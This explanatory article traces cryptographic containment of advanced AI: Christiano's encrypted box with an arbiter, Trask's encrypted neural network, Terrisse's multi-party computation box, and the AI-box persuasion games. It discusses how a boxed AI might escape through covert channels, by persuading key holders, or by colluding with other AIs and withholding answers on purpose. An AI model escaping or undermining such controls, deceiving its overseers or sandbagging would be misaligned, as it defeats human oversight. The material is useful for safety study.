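# Why cryptographic containment of advanced AI lost favor among safety researchers

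## Boxing an AI, and computing on data that stays encrypted

Cryptographic containment is a proposal to encrypt an AI system that nobody yet trusts and run it in that form. The host computer handles only scrambled numbers, and the AI's output stays unreadable until someone with the key decrypts a chosen piece of it. In most versions, a simple program called the *arbiter* checks that piece first. A few people worked out such schemes in the 2010s, mostly on internet forums. The idea never became a main line of work in AI safety, though researchers in the field have since found other uses for the tools behind it.

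Cryptographic containment combines two ideas that developed separately. The first is *boxing*, also called containment or confinement, which means restricting the channels through which an AI can affect or communicate with the world. The second comes from cryptography, where researchers have found ways to compute on data without decrypting it.

### Boxing without encryption

The simplest boxed AI is an *oracle*, which Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) define in *Thinking inside the box* as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. An oracle might propose a drug or find the flaw in a proof, and people would decide what to do with the answer. The three thought even an oracle would be hard to make safe. Its answers change what readers do, so it can still affect the world, and how much it can safely say became a separate research topic.

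The philosopher David Chalmers had described the extreme case of boxing in 2010, calling it the "leakproof singularity". People would build advanced AI inside a simulated world from which nothing could leak, watch how it behaved, and only then decide whether to give it access to ours. Chalmers concluded that a truly leakproof version was impossible or useless, because watching the simulation lets information out and there is no point in running one that nobody watches. He also worried about information leaking in. A very intelligent system might work out from human texts, or just from quirks in the design of its world, what behavior would persuade its observers to release it. He still recommended virtual worlds for early systems because he considered them safer than robot bodies.

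Yampolskiy (2012), in *Leakproofing the Singularity*, restated this as a computer security problem. He defined the AI confinement problem as keeping an intelligent program in an environment from which it can exchange no information with the outside, through legitimate or covert channels, unless whoever runs the confinement has authorized the exchange. The terms come from 1970s operating-systems research on how to stop a program that handles a customer's data from passing the data on. A legitimate channel is one the program is supposed to use, such as the bill it sends to the customer. A covert channel is one that nobody meant to carry information. Cryptographers use a similar term, *side channel*, for an unintended leak through heat, radiation or timing. Yampolskiy hoped only that his own protocol might delay the harm from a superintelligence while people drew some benefit from it.

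In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, which expanded a shorter 2016 paper, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) considered how existing software could be used to contain an AI. They described containment as "not a long-term solution" but a way to test an AI while its developers work on properties that would make the box unnecessary, such as corrigibility, a disposition to help its makers find and fix its faults, or at least not to resist them. Every major product they examined for isolating a program from the rest of a machine had had critical vulnerabilities within the previous two years, and the rate of new discoveries suggested that there were many more.

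Disconnecting the machine from the internet gives only limited protection. An AI could still falsify its tests, interfere with the monitoring, or alter the hardware so that part of it survives the experiment. Babcock and his co-authors therefore wanted several different kinds of barriers used together, so that a bug in one would not defeat them all. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a later survey, describes much the same weak points: hardware that a confined AI could turn into a covert transmitter, and human overseers it could persuade.

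By 2020 Yampolskiy had grown more pessimistic. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he called powerful AI systems uncontainable, partly because of a theorem by Alfonseca and colleagues that no procedure can decide, for every possible program and input, whether running the program will harm people. If a program is modified to do harm as soon as it finishes, predicting the harm requires predicting whether the original program ever finishes, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can do that. But the theorem only rules out a method that works for all programs, as Yampolskiy noted, and a box can keep a program's effects in without predicting what the program will do. The bugs regularly found in real sandboxes are stronger evidence that containment can fail.

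Cryptography looked promising as a way to avoid those bugs. A sandbox is secure only if thousands of lines of ordinary code contain no serious mistake, while a cipher's security depends on a mathematical problem that people can state in a line or two. In the 2012 paper, Yampolskiy suggested encrypting important modules of an AI so that it could use them but not study them. Encrypting the whole program is the obvious next step.

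### Computing on encrypted bits

Ordinary encryption protects a file while it travels or sits on a disk. Someone has to decrypt the file before using its contents, which exposes them to whoever controls the machine. *Fully homomorphic encryption* (FHE) removes that step by allowing any computation to run on encrypted data. The result is also encrypted, and only the holder of the secret key can read it.

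*Alice and Bob in Cipherspace* (Hayes, 2012) traces the idea of computing on encrypted data to 1978, when Ron Rivest, Len Adleman and Michael Dertouzos asked whether a scheme for it could exist. The RSA cipher, which Rivest and Adleman had recently invented with Adi Shamir, already allowed multiplication. The product of two RSA ciphertexts (encrypted messages) decrypts to the product of the two messages, but RSA has no equivalent for addition. In 2005 Dan Boneh, Eu-Jin Goh and Kobbi Nissim devised a scheme that allowed unlimited additions followed by a single multiplication. In 2009 Craig Gentry, a graduate student at Stanford, found a scheme that allowed any number of both.

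Addition and multiplication are enough because any computation can be expressed as a circuit built from the two (Schneier, 2009, *Homomorphic Encryption Breakthrough*). On single bits, with 1 + 1 counted as 0, addition gives 1 only when the two bits differ, and multiplication gives 1 only when both are 1. Adding 1 flips a bit. A large enough circuit of these operations can do whatever a computer can do in a fixed number of steps.

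A program is data, so its source code can be encrypted. Someone else can then run the program without learning anything about it except its length, and the output is encrypted too. Nobody knew whether the necessary encryption could exist until Gentry's discovery in 2009. A year later, Christiano (2010) made this point about programs in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* and proposed running a dangerous AI that way.

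A scheme by van Dijk, Gentry and colleagues (2010), in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption over the Integers*, uses nothing beyond whole-number arithmetic, and a shrunken version of it shows how the thing works. The secret key is an odd number *p*. To encrypt a bit *m*, which is 0 or 1, pick a random whole number *q* and a small random number *r*, and compute

*c* = *pq* + 2*r* + *m*.

Decrypting *c* means dividing it by *p* and keeping the remainder, which is 2*r* + *m* as long as that number is smaller than *p*. Since 2*r* is always even, the remainder is odd when *m* is 1 and even when *m* is 0.

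Let *p* be 101. With *q* = 7 and *r* = 2, the bit 1 becomes 707 + 4 + 1 = 712. With *q* = 5 and *r* = 3, the bit 0 becomes 505 + 6 + 0 = 511. Someone who has only these two numbers can now add them and multiply them, and the holder of the key can decrypt what results:

| | Number | Remainder modulo 101 | Decrypted bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption of 1 | 712 | 5 | 1 |
| Encryption of 0 | 511 | 6 | 0 |
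| Sum | 1,223 | 11 | 1 (correct: 1 + 0 = 1) |
| Product | 363,832 | 30 | 0 (correct: 1 × 0 = 0) |
| Product times 712 | 259,048,384 | 49 | 1 (wrong: 0 × 1 = 0) |

The arithmetic works because adding multiples of 101, or multiplying them by whole numbers, gives multiples of 101. If the ciphertexts are 101*a* + 5 and 101*b* + 6, their sum is 101(*a* + *b*) + 11 and their product is 101(101*ab* + 6*a* + 5*b*) + 30. The remainders, 11 and 30, are the sum and product of 5 and 6.

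The last row shows how multiplication increases the *noise*, cryptographers' term for the small random disturbance that hides the message. The noise here is the remainders 5 and 6, and one multiplication raised it to 30. Another multiplication, by 5, raises it to 150, which is more than 101. Dividing by 101 then leaves 49, an odd number, so the decrypted bit is wrong. Hayes's rule of thumb for schemes of this kind is that each addition roughly doubles the noise and each multiplication squares it. A larger *p* allows more operations, but the number is always limited.

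Decrypting the data before the noise gets too high and encrypting it again would reset the noise, but this requires the secret key, which the machine doing the computation must not have. Gentry noticed that decryption is itself a computation, so the scheme can perform it on encrypted data. The machine receives the secret key in encrypted form. It runs the decryption procedure homomorphically, with the noisy ciphertext and the encrypted key as inputs, and obtains a new ciphertext of the same bit. The new ciphertext's noise comes only from the decryption procedure, regardless of how much noise the old one had, and the bit stays encrypted throughout.

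This refreshing step is called *bootstrapping*. It works only if the decryption procedure is short enough to finish before its own noise makes the result unreadable. The procedure in Gentry's first attempt was too long, and simplifying it required a larger and more complicated key. Bootstrapping also takes a lot of computation. Each refresh took 30 minutes in the early implementation by Gentry and Shai Halevi, so the *overhead*, the factor by which working on encrypted data increases the computation required, was enormous.

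The toy scheme needs *p* for both encryption and decryption. The full scheme has a public key, which is a list of encryptions of 0, and anyone can encrypt a bit by adding it to the sum of a random selection from the list. For example, 511 encrypts 0, and adding 1 gives 512, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 101 and decrypts to 1. Whoever runs the computation can therefore add new encrypted data without being able to decrypt any.

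The toy example is insecure because its numbers are so small. An eavesdropper who guesses that the noise is below 10 can subtract small numbers from 712 and 511 until the results share a large common factor, and soon reaches 707 and 505, which share 101. The real scheme uses such long numbers, and noise from such a wide range, that nobody knows how to do this search in a reasonable time. Finding a hidden number from a list of its near-multiples is called the approximate greatest common divisor problem, and van Dijk and colleagues proved that anyone who could break their basic scheme could also solve it. Gentry's original scheme relies instead on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in a space of many dimensions.

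### Splitting a secret among several holders

FHE lets a single machine do the whole computation, while *secure multi-party computation* (MPC) divides it among several parties who don't see each other's data. Many MPC protocols build on *secret sharing*, which splits a secret into pieces so that only a large enough group of holders can rebuild it.

Suppose the secret is 5 and all arithmetic is modulo 11, so that 0 follows 10. A random slope, say 3, gives the line 5 + 3*x*, whose value at *x* = 0 is the secret. The three holders receive the line's values at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14, or 8, 0 and 3 modulo 11.

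Any two holders can find the line, since two points determine it. From *x* = 1 to *x* = 2, the value goes from 8 to 0, a change of −8, which is 3 modulo 11. The slope is therefore 3, and the value at *x* = 0 is 8 − 3 = 5.

A holder learns nothing about the secret from one share alone, because each of the eleven possible secrets fits that share with exactly one slope, and every slope was equally likely. For example, the share 8 fits a secret of 5 with slope 3, a secret of 0 with slope 8, and a secret of 10 with slope 9.

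The holders can add two shared secrets without communicating. If the second secret is 4, on the line 4 + 6*x*, its shares are 10, 5 and 0. Each holder adds their two shares, and the sums are 7, 5 and 3. These lie on the line 9 + 9*x*, whose value at 0 is 9, the sum of 5 and 4.

Multiplication is harder because the product of two lines is a curve with an *x*² term, which two points don't determine. If each holder multiplies their two shares, the results are 3, 0 and 0. The first two holders would get 6 if they treated their results as points on a line, but the right answer is 5 × 4 = 20, or 9 modulo 11. All three holders together can recover the 9 by taking three times the first result, minus three times the second, plus the third. Multiplying by another line would require a fourth holder.

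So after each multiplication the holders bring the curve back to a line. Each holder splits its local result into fresh shares along a new random line and sends one share to each of the others. Each then combines the shares it received by the same formula (three times the first, minus three times the second, plus the third), which gives them shares of 9 on a straight line. This exchange of messages is the overhead of MPC. A large computation contains many multiplications, and when one depends on the result of another, the holders must wait for the messages to arrive.

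### What the security rests on

The two examples are safe for different reasons. The integer scheme has *computational* security, which means it holds as long as the approximate greatest common divisor problem is too hard for the attacker. An attacker with unlimited computing power could try every possible *p* until the ciphertexts made sense. Nobody has proved that the problem is hard. Cryptographers trust that it is because people have tried to solve it quickly and failed. This kind of security assumes a limit on what the attacker can work out, and an attacker inside a box may be cleverer than any person.

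Secret sharing has *information-theoretic* security, which holds against unlimited computing power. Someone who has only one share, with the value 8, cannot rule out any secret from 0 to 10. But two holders who pool their shares can recover the secret, and so can a thief who steals two. The security therefore depends on keeping the people and machines that hold the shares apart, rather than on a mathematical conjecture.

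Threshold keys also come up in discussions of cryptography and AI safety. A *threshold key* is a decryption key split among *n* holders so that at least *m* of them must agree to use it. In well-designed versions, each holder contributes a partial decryption, and the complete key never exists in one place.

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For instance, a company could prove that an output came from running a particular secret program on a given input, without showing the program.

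A *secure enclave* is a part of a chip that runs code hidden from the machine's owner. It can attest to which code it ran by signing a statement with a key built into the hardware. Enclaves run far faster than FHE because they compute on unencrypted data. They are secure only if the manufacturer built the chip well and nobody finds a way to read the enclave's contents from outside.

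## The case for running a dangerous AI under encryption

*Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* (Gentry, 2010) presented fully homomorphic encryption as a way for people to use cloud computing while keeping their data private. Christiano wanted to use the same encryption on a dangerous program, to protect the computer running it, and everyone outside that computer, from what the program might do.

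### Christiano's scheme

The scheme in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* starts with a self-improving AI called Hal, which is extremely capable and probably dangerous. Hal's owner wants it to write the code of a *friendly* AI, one that people can trust to act in their interest. Christiano assumed that researchers would by then have an automatic test that only friendly AIs could pass, but many of his readers doubted that they would.

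With such a test, nobody has to read anything Hal writes until a program has approved it. But Hal still runs on a computer, and computers give off heat and electromagnetic radiation. Christiano found it hard to say what a superintelligence could do with those. His procedure was meant to make them useless to it:

1. The owner creates a public key and a secret key, and keeps the secret key well away from the computer that will run Hal.
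2. With the public key, the owner encrypts Hal's source code and whatever information about the world Hal is supposed to have.
3. The computer runs the encrypted Hal, which can write to an output channel. Everything in the channel is encrypted too.
4. After a set time, the owner destroys Hal and keeps only the encrypted contents of the channel.
5. The computer runs the arbiter on those contents, still under encryption. The result is a single encrypted bit, which is 1 if the channel contains the code of a friendly AI and 0 if it doesn't.
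6. The owner decrypts that bit. If it is 0, the procedure ends there.
7. If the bit is 1, the computer runs the new AI under encryption, and the owner decrypts only what that AI outputs.

Christiano said that the only program FHE leaves running openly on the processor is an interpreter, which carries out instructions given to it as input, and that Hal's encrypted code is this input. He was replying to readers who thought Hal's own instructions would run openly. Another reader cited a proof by Barak and colleagues that no method can scramble every program so that people who run it learn only its outputs. That proof doesn't apply to FHE because it concerns *obfuscation*, where whoever runs the scrambled program can read the results, while under FHE the results they get are encrypted.

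The order of the steps protects the arbiter. Hal no longer exists when the arbiter runs, so it can't watch the arbiter work or try a different message when the first one fails. Hal leaves behind a string of bits of an agreed length, and it controlled only the string's decrypted contents. One reader asked what would stop Hal from swapping the arbiter for a corrupted copy. The answer in the thread was that Hal has no access to the arbiter, because the owner runs it separately and encrypts its surroundings as well.

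The arbiter also has to be simple. People can prove how a short program will behave on every possible input, but they can't do this for a human reader. The advice in the thread was "Don't make an arbiter more powerful than you can verify", and arbiters simple enough to verify in 2010 could supposedly get useful work out of a dangerous AI.

### Why an encrypted AI would have no detectable effect

Christiano's security argument is a *reduction*, the usual way cryptographers show that breaking one thing would mean breaking another. He argued that if Hal could do anything noticeable from inside the encryption, somebody could use Hal to break the encryption scheme. Since the scheme is secure, Hal can't do anything noticeable.

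The argument depends on what "secure" means. A public-key scheme is secure if nobody without the secret key can tell the encryptions of two messages apart noticeably better than by guessing, even if they know what the two messages are. Take any two messages *m*₀ and *m*₁ of the same length, and any test *D* that someone could carry out in a feasible amount of time without the key. Then the difference

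| Pr[*D* answers yes to an encryption of *m*₀] − Pr[*D* answers yes to an encryption of *m*₁] |

must be too small to matter.

Now let *m*₀ be Hal's code and *m*₁ a harmless program, padded to the same length. Suppose that running the encrypted Hal makes the building overheat 60% of the time, and running the encrypted harmless program does so 10% of the time. Someone who has one of the two ciphertexts can try to tell which it is by running it and watching the building. If they guess "Hal" when the building overheats and "harmless" otherwise, they are right 60% of the time with Hal and 90% with the harmless program. If each ciphertext was equally likely, they are right 75% of the time overall, compared with 50% for guessing blindly. They have broken the scheme without the key, which contradicts the assumption that it is secure.

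The same reasoning that covers overheating also covers a radio signal, a pattern of delays, a failed power grid, or a change in what an engineer decides to do the next day. If anyone could detect the difference, they could use it to break the encryption. But the attacker in the argument has to run Hal to watch it, so the scheme must resist attacks that use at least as much computation as Hal does.

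Encryption limits what an AI can make its host computer do. The host works through a fixed list of additions and multiplications. Most programs can branch, pause or skip ahead depending on their results so far, but an encrypted program can't make its host do any of this because the host can't decrypt the results. One reader of Christiano's post suggested that Hal might send Morse code by alternating long and short computations. Someone replied that there is no way to give an encrypted program a pause button. Hal's thoughts do change the numbers in the computer's memory, but without the key those numbers look the same as any other program's.

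Another reader wondered if Hal could choose its thoughts so that their encryptions spelled out a message. Some ciphers would allow this. For example, it is easy to find a message whose encryption under basic RSA begins with 001001. But homomorphic encryption adds random numbers that Hal doesn't know. In the toy scheme with the key 101, the number 712 is an encryption of 1, but so is 912 (with *q* = 9 and *r* = 1). Hal would know only that the bit was 1, and couldn't predict which number was in the machine.

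The proof compares Hal with a harmless program of the same size that runs for the same time, so it does not show that Hal can do no harm. Even the harmless program uses electricity and warms the room. The security is also only computational, which is why Christiano promised only that there would be no "computationally detectable" effect.

The proof applies only to observers without the key. The observer in the reduction is in effect the whole world outside the computer, so the key must be absent from that world or isolated well enough to make no difference. If the key is in a safe in the next room, something nearby can tell Hal's ciphertext from a harmless one, and the proof no longer covers anything the key can affect. Christiano therefore wanted Hal "sufficiently isolated from the private key". He worried that a computer using the key might leak it through radiation, and considered replacing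 the original key with a limited one that could decrypt only approved outputs, but he didn't yet know how to make one.

The guarantee also doesn't cover anything the owner decrypts. The arbiter's verdict and the output of the AI that passes both reach a person who will act on them, and encryption doesn't show whether the arbiter was right to pass that AI.

Even so, the scheme promised security that did not depend on outthinking the AI, which no ordinary sandbox could offer. In the comments, Christiano listed the ways his box might fail, all of which would be his own errors about mathematics or physics: his proof might contain a mistake, the laws of physics might differ from what physicists expect, or the mathematical problem might be easier than he supposed. He wrote that there was "no opportunity for an AI to outthink me if I am right". He admitted that real cryptographic systems often fail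 because of bugs in the surrounding software, but he expected this system to be very simple.

### A quarantine for answers that a program can check

So many readers objected to the friendliness test that Christiano edited the post to say that the test wasn't the point. He was describing a general way to quarantine dangerous code, "at great expense", by forcing all of its output through a filter of the owner's choosing. Friendly AI was one example of what an owner might ask for.

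The quarantine works best on problems with a single correct answer that a program can check. Suppose the owner wants the prime factors of a very large number. The arbiter passes the proposed factors only if they are all prime and their product is the original number. If the answer must list the factors in order of size, only one string of bits can get through. A hostile AI can then influence the owner only by supplying that string or withholding it.

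Most interesting problems have many correct answers. A theorem can have many valid proofs, and an AI could pick one that also contains a threat or dangerous code. Christiano took up this problem in a second post, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, on December 20, 2010. He imagined a hostile genie in a bottle with a filter that tells the owner only whether the genie has given it a valid proof. The filter accepts messages for a fixed time, such as ten minutes, and always reports exactly when that time ends, so the genie can't communicate through the timing of the report.

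The owner can still extract an entire proof from these yes-or-no reports. They first ask for a proof one bit long, then two bits, and so on until the filter reports a success. Suppose that happens at four bits. The owner then asks for a four-bit proof that begins with 0. If the answer is no, the proof must begin with 1, so the owner next asks for one that begins with 10. If the answer is yes, the owner tries 100 and, after a no, 1010. If the answer is no again, the proof must be 1011. The owner has used four questions to find the length and four more to find the bits. This method yields the shortest proof that the AI could find, or the first in numerical order if it could find several of that length. A real proof would be far longer and would take two questions per bit, but Christiano knew of tricks from complexity theory that would cut the number of questions for a trillion-bit proof to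 about 80.

If the AI answers as well as it can, it can't influence which proof comes out. It can't pass off a bad proof as a good one, because the filter checks, but it can pretend that it didn't find one. Christiano wanted to prevent this by having the owner use a new AI for each question, rewarding it for success and punishing it for failure. Readers replied that the AIs might cooperate without communicating. Each could withhold the proofs it didn't like and accept its punishment, so that the process would end in a proof that served them all. Christiano eventually agreed, and added a note that the scheme "doesn't work at all".

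That retraction applies to the incentives. The box doesn't depend on them, and neither does its use for problems with a single answer, where the AI gains nothing by refusing except keeping the answer from its owner. In a prominent disclaimer in the second post, however, Christiano said that he did not think boxing was a good idea and would much prefer that nobody came close to building such an AI. He thought boxing was still worth studying because people may not be able to control when a dangerous AI becomes possible, and because working rigorously on how to contain one was good practice for designing safe ones.

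### Trask's encrypted neural network

Christiano's scheme was theoretical, and he left the design of his AI program, Hal, unspecified. By March 2017, when most AI research used neural networks, Andrew Trask had published a tutorial with working code for training a small neural network in encrypted form (Trask, 2017). Trask also worked on OpenMined, an open-source project for privacy-preserving AI.

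A neural network multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes the sums through a nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights after each example to reduce the network's error, so everything the network has learned is in the weights. Trask encrypted the weights and left the data readable, the reverse of most earlier work.

Adding and multiplying are what homomorphic encryption does, but the curve is a problem. Trask's network used the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + *e*^−*x*), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. He replaced it with the first four terms of its Taylor series, which need only multiplication, addition and fixed fractions:

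1/2 + *x*/4 − *x*³/48 + *x*⁵/480.

At *x* = 1 this gives 0.7313, close to the true value of 0.7311. At *x* = 4 it gives 2.3 instead of 0.98, so the sums inside the network have to stay small. The encryption handled only whole numbers, so Trask multiplied all his decimals by a large factor and divided it out afterwards. To multiply 0.2 by 0.5, for example, the network could multiply 200 by 500 and divide the result by 1,000 twice.

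The network could learn without anyone using the secret key. It computed an encrypted prediction and subtracted the correct answer, which anyone could encrypt with the public key. It then used the encrypted difference to adjust its encrypted weights. Trask first tried this on XOR, the function that gives 1 when two bits differ. He then trained a network with eight hidden units to tell favorable film reviews from unfavorable ones, at about two reviews per second. After 1,042 reviews, it had put 75.6% of them on the correct side of its running average. Guessing would get about half right.

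Trask's tutorial showed that an encrypted network can learn something, but it didn't test containment. Trask called his code a toy. He chose an encryption scheme that was easy to explain and, in his words, "possibly less secure" than the leading ones. He also decrypted the predictions during training to check the network's progress, so the training program had the secret key.

Trask claimed two benefits, the first of which was protection from theft. A company could send an encrypted network to a hospital, which would train it on its own records and send it back. The hospital couldn't copy or use the network, and the records would never leave the building. The company could then decrypt the network, encrypt it again under a different key, and send it to the next hospital. Encrypting the data instead would require all the hospitals to share one key.

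The other benefit was control, because an encrypted network's predictions are encrypted too. Trask presumed that they couldn't affect the outside world unless they were decrypted. Whoever held the key could release the AI entirely or decrypt one prediction at a time, which seemed safer to him. The last application on his list was "Controlled Superintelligence", a network that could reach any level of intelligence but could produce only gibberish without the key.

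He also wrote that, from the AI's point of view, the whole outside world would be encrypted. His demonstration didn't fit this description because the network learned from unencrypted film reviews. The encryption cut off the network's output rather than its input.

Trask's version also leaves out most of Christiano's precautions. In Christiano's scheme, the AI's owner sees only a yes or no until a program has approved the output, and by then the original AI is gone. Trask's key holder decides which predictions to decrypt, reads them, and keeps running the network. This relies heavily on one person's judgment, but it needs no automatic test of friendliness and would work for questions whose answers no program can check.

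Not everyone took the tutorial as a proposal about superintelligence. In *Building Safe A.I*, a forum thread about the tutorial, one defender described it as a way to stop bad actors from tampering with an AI before it became powerful, and said it was never meant to solve the control problem. Trask's colleagues in encrypted machine learning were mostly interested in privacy. In *Private Image Analysis with MPC*, a tutorial from that September, Dahl (2017) thanked Trask and used multi-party computation in the hope that patients would be more willing to contribute their health records. Dahl pointed out that training on encrypted data also hides the finished model from everyone.

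Trask's version was the one that reached the AI safety literature. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) surveys work on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that at least matches people across a wide range of tasks. It warns that keeping a highly intelligent AGI in a box may be infeasible, though a box might still be useful for more limited systems. It then describes, in four sentences, homomorphic encryption as one way to box an AGI. According to the review, Trask had shown how to train homomorphically encrypted networks, their predictions and actions come out encrypted, and a human with the key can choose when to decrypt them.

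The passage mentions neither the arbiter nor the reduction. It says encryption could box an AI, but not why anyone might believe the box would hold or how to decide what to decrypt. *Cryptographic and Auxiliary Approaches Relevant for AI*, a later survey, also repeats Trask's two benefits.

### Terrisse's three computers

Lysandre Terrisse, a university student, came across the passage in the review in August 2022. He announced in *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* (Terrisse, 2023), the first of a series of posts, that he would build the safest cryptographic box in the world. He wanted it to require no computational assumptions, so that it would hold even against an AI with unlimited computing power, which Christiano's reduction can't guarantee.

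Terrisse's first candidate was an encryption scheme for quantum computers, but he found a flaw in it about four months later. *Disproving and partially fixing a fully homomorphic encryption scheme with perfect secrecy* (Terrisse, 2024) reports the flaw and also describes a simpler arrangement with two helpers. The owner writes the program as a string of bits and XORs each one with a random bit. One helper gets the random bits and the other gets the results, so neither learns anything about the program. Both helpers do the same computation on their bits, and the owner XORs their answers together.

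Suppose the program's bits are 1 and 0 and both random bits are 1. One helper then has 1 and 1, and the other has 0 and 1. To find the XOR of the two program bits, each helper XORs their own two bits, getting 0 and 1, which combine to the correct answer, 1. But the method fails for AND, which multiplies bits. The helpers would get 1 and 0, which also combine to 1, although 1 AND 0 is 0. Terrisse had a computer try every other pair of two-bit functions that the helpers might apply, and it found that they could compute only functions that can be built from XOR, which aren't enough to run an arbitrary program.

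In the 1980s, two groups of cryptographers independently found ways for three or more parties to compute any function on secret data with perfect secrecy. In July 2026 Terrisse proposed using one of these protocols, by David Chaum, Claude Crépeau and Ivan Damgård, to box an AI. He announced the proposal in a comment under *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, arguing that multi-party computation (MPC) was both safer than fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) and orders of magnitude faster. MPC doesn't accumulate noise, so it needs no bootstrapping.

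The owner starts with a public interpreter and a secret program, as in Christiano's scheme. To *share* the program, the owner splits every bit into three shares, using a random line for each bit, just as 5 became 8, 0 and 3 in the earlier example. Alice, Bob and Charlie each have a computer and get one share of every bit. Terrisse's arithmetic used four values instead of the example's eleven. Four is the minimum because the secret and the three shares each need their own position on the line, and with these four values addition works like XOR.

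Next, the three of them *compute* by applying the interpreter to their shares, one gate at a time. An XOR is an addition and needs no communication. After an AND, the new shares lie on a curve instead of a line, so the three have to communicate to convert them back to shares on a line.

The earlier example did this by splitting each result into fresh shares. This protocol instead uses a random number that none of the three knows. To create it, each contributes a random number in shared form, and they add up the shares. Suppose, modulo 11 again, that the secret product is 9 and the random number is 4. The three add their shares of the two numbers and publish the results, which reveal the sum, 13, or 2 modulo 11. Since the random number could have been anything, nobody can learn anything about the 9 from the 2. The three also hold shares of the random number that lie on a line, say 10, 5 and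 0 on 4 + 6*x*. Each subtracts their share from the published 2, which gives 3, 8 and 2. These lie on the line 9 + 5*x*, so the three now hold ordinary shares of 9 without anyone having seen it.

When the interpreter finishes, the parties *reveal* the result by sending their final shares to the owner, who combines them. The owner only has to split the program at the start and combine the shares at the end, no matter how long the program runs.

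Alice's computer holds only random numbers. Her shares of the program are equally likely to have any value, whatever the program is, and so is everything she receives during the computation, because a random number masks it. Terrisse concluded from this, as Christiano had from the reduction, that the program could not make Alice's computer blow up. Alice would learn something about the program from the explosion, and the protocol rules that out. In Terrisse's argument, Hal and a harmless program have exactly the same probability of producing any given effect, whereas Christiano's shows only that no feasible test could tell their effects apart.

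Terrisse demonstrated the protocol with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. With a suitable starting grid, these rules can carry out any computation that a computer can, so the rules serve as the public interpreter and the starting grid as the secret program. Alice, Bob and Charlie would know only the grid's size and the number of steps to run. The owner can add empty space and extra steps so that they learn only an upper limit on the program's true size and running time.

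He ran a large, constantly growing pattern called Breeder 1 this way, at about a third of its normal speed. This shows that the arithmetic works for a system that can in principle run any program. The run didn't test the isolation, because all three "computers" were lists of numbers in one machine's memory.

The proof depends on isolating the three computers. It shows that nothing unusual can happen around Alice's, Bob's, or Charlie's computer when each is considered separately. But any two of them together hold enough information to reconstruct everything the AI is thinking, so the guarantee fails if Alice and Bob compare their shares or if a device can pick up faint signals from both of their machines. Terrisse's scheme therefore has to keep the three computers away from one another, just as Christiano's has to keep the computer away from the key. Terrisse proposed housing the three computers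 in separate, shielded facilities with only the necessary wires between them.

With five computers, the owner can hide each bit on a random curve with an *x*² term instead of a line. Any two holders can then pool their shares without learning anything, and it would take three to reconstruct the program. Terrisse's version also assumes that every participant follows the instructions, has a good source of random numbers, and can send private messages to each of the others. The original protocol has extra steps to handle participants who cheat.

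The owner can read all of the AI's output. The three holders could add an arbiter to this design by running it on their shares of the output and revealing only its one-bit verdict, but Terrisse was less interested than Christiano in getting answers out of the AI. When a reader of his first post asked what use a box was if nothing came out of it, Terrisse replied that he didn't think running a superintelligence was ever useful. He argued only that running one inside a cryptographic box was better than running it outside.

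## The objection that people and checkers are the weak link

Terrisse was content with a box that produced no output. But anyone who wants a drug, a proof or a program from the AI eventually has to decrypt some of its output, and then a person or a program has to judge it. The security arguments for the encryption don't cover that step.

Critics conclude that encryption blocks the wrong escape route. Even with a perfect cipher, the AI can affect the world through the answer its owner asked for, and because that is its only route, it can put all its ability into that answer. The owner asked because the AI is better at the subject than people are, which also makes people poor judges of the answer. If the AI can design a cure that works and also does something else, it could escape without attacking the cipher, and a stronger cipher wouldn't prevent this.

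The owner might also open the box without any persuasion. In the comments on *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Christiano couldn't believe that a quarantine would last long once the AI was useful to society. He thought people would almost certainly release it even if it never said a word. One reader worried that whoever can decrypt an approved answer could also decrypt a rejected one out of curiosity, and Christiano agreed that this was a problem. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* he considered whether work on boxes might encourage recklessness, but he guessed that people who thought through the precautions would mostly become more afraid of the AI.

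Forum readers made the same complaint about Trask's encrypted network in 2017. One wrote that a superintelligence could probably escape by convincing the key holder or by some less direct, unforeseen route. Another thought the danger was an AI that pursues the wrong goal, which hiding its outputs wouldn't correct. A third thought the box might contain the AI if its social skills were too limited for it to talk anyone into using the key. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how persuasive the AI is and how much it can say.

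### The AI-box games

The best-known evidence on persuasion comes from a role-playing game. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, kept meeting people who were sure that a boxed AI could not talk them into releasing it. In 2002 he offered to play the AI in a private text chat of at least two hours. The other player, the *gatekeeper*, would receive $10 if the AI was still in the box at the end. Nathan Russell played in March for that sum and David McFadzean in July for $20, and both let him out.

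After the second game Yudkowsky wrote down rules for anyone who wanted to try it:

- The AI player can't offer the gatekeeper money or make threats outside the game.
- The release must be voluntary. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words doesn't count, and neither does getting them to accept a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape.
- The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up, but may be illogical, drop out of character, or simply refuse.
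- If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say "here it is", and both players treat the cure as real.
- Neither player reveals anything except the result, unless both agree.

Yudkowsky wanted secrecy so that nobody could read the winning argument and say it wouldn't have worked on them. But the secrecy also prevents anyone from checking whether the argument would persuade someone guarding a real AI. He called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

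In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky recounts playing three more games after people began offering him stakes in the thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the next two and stopped, because he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose. He thought these players were curious rather than convinced that they could resist. The gatekeeper who released him later said he had planned to ignore the money because he wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. The gatekeeper doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real reason outside the game to win.

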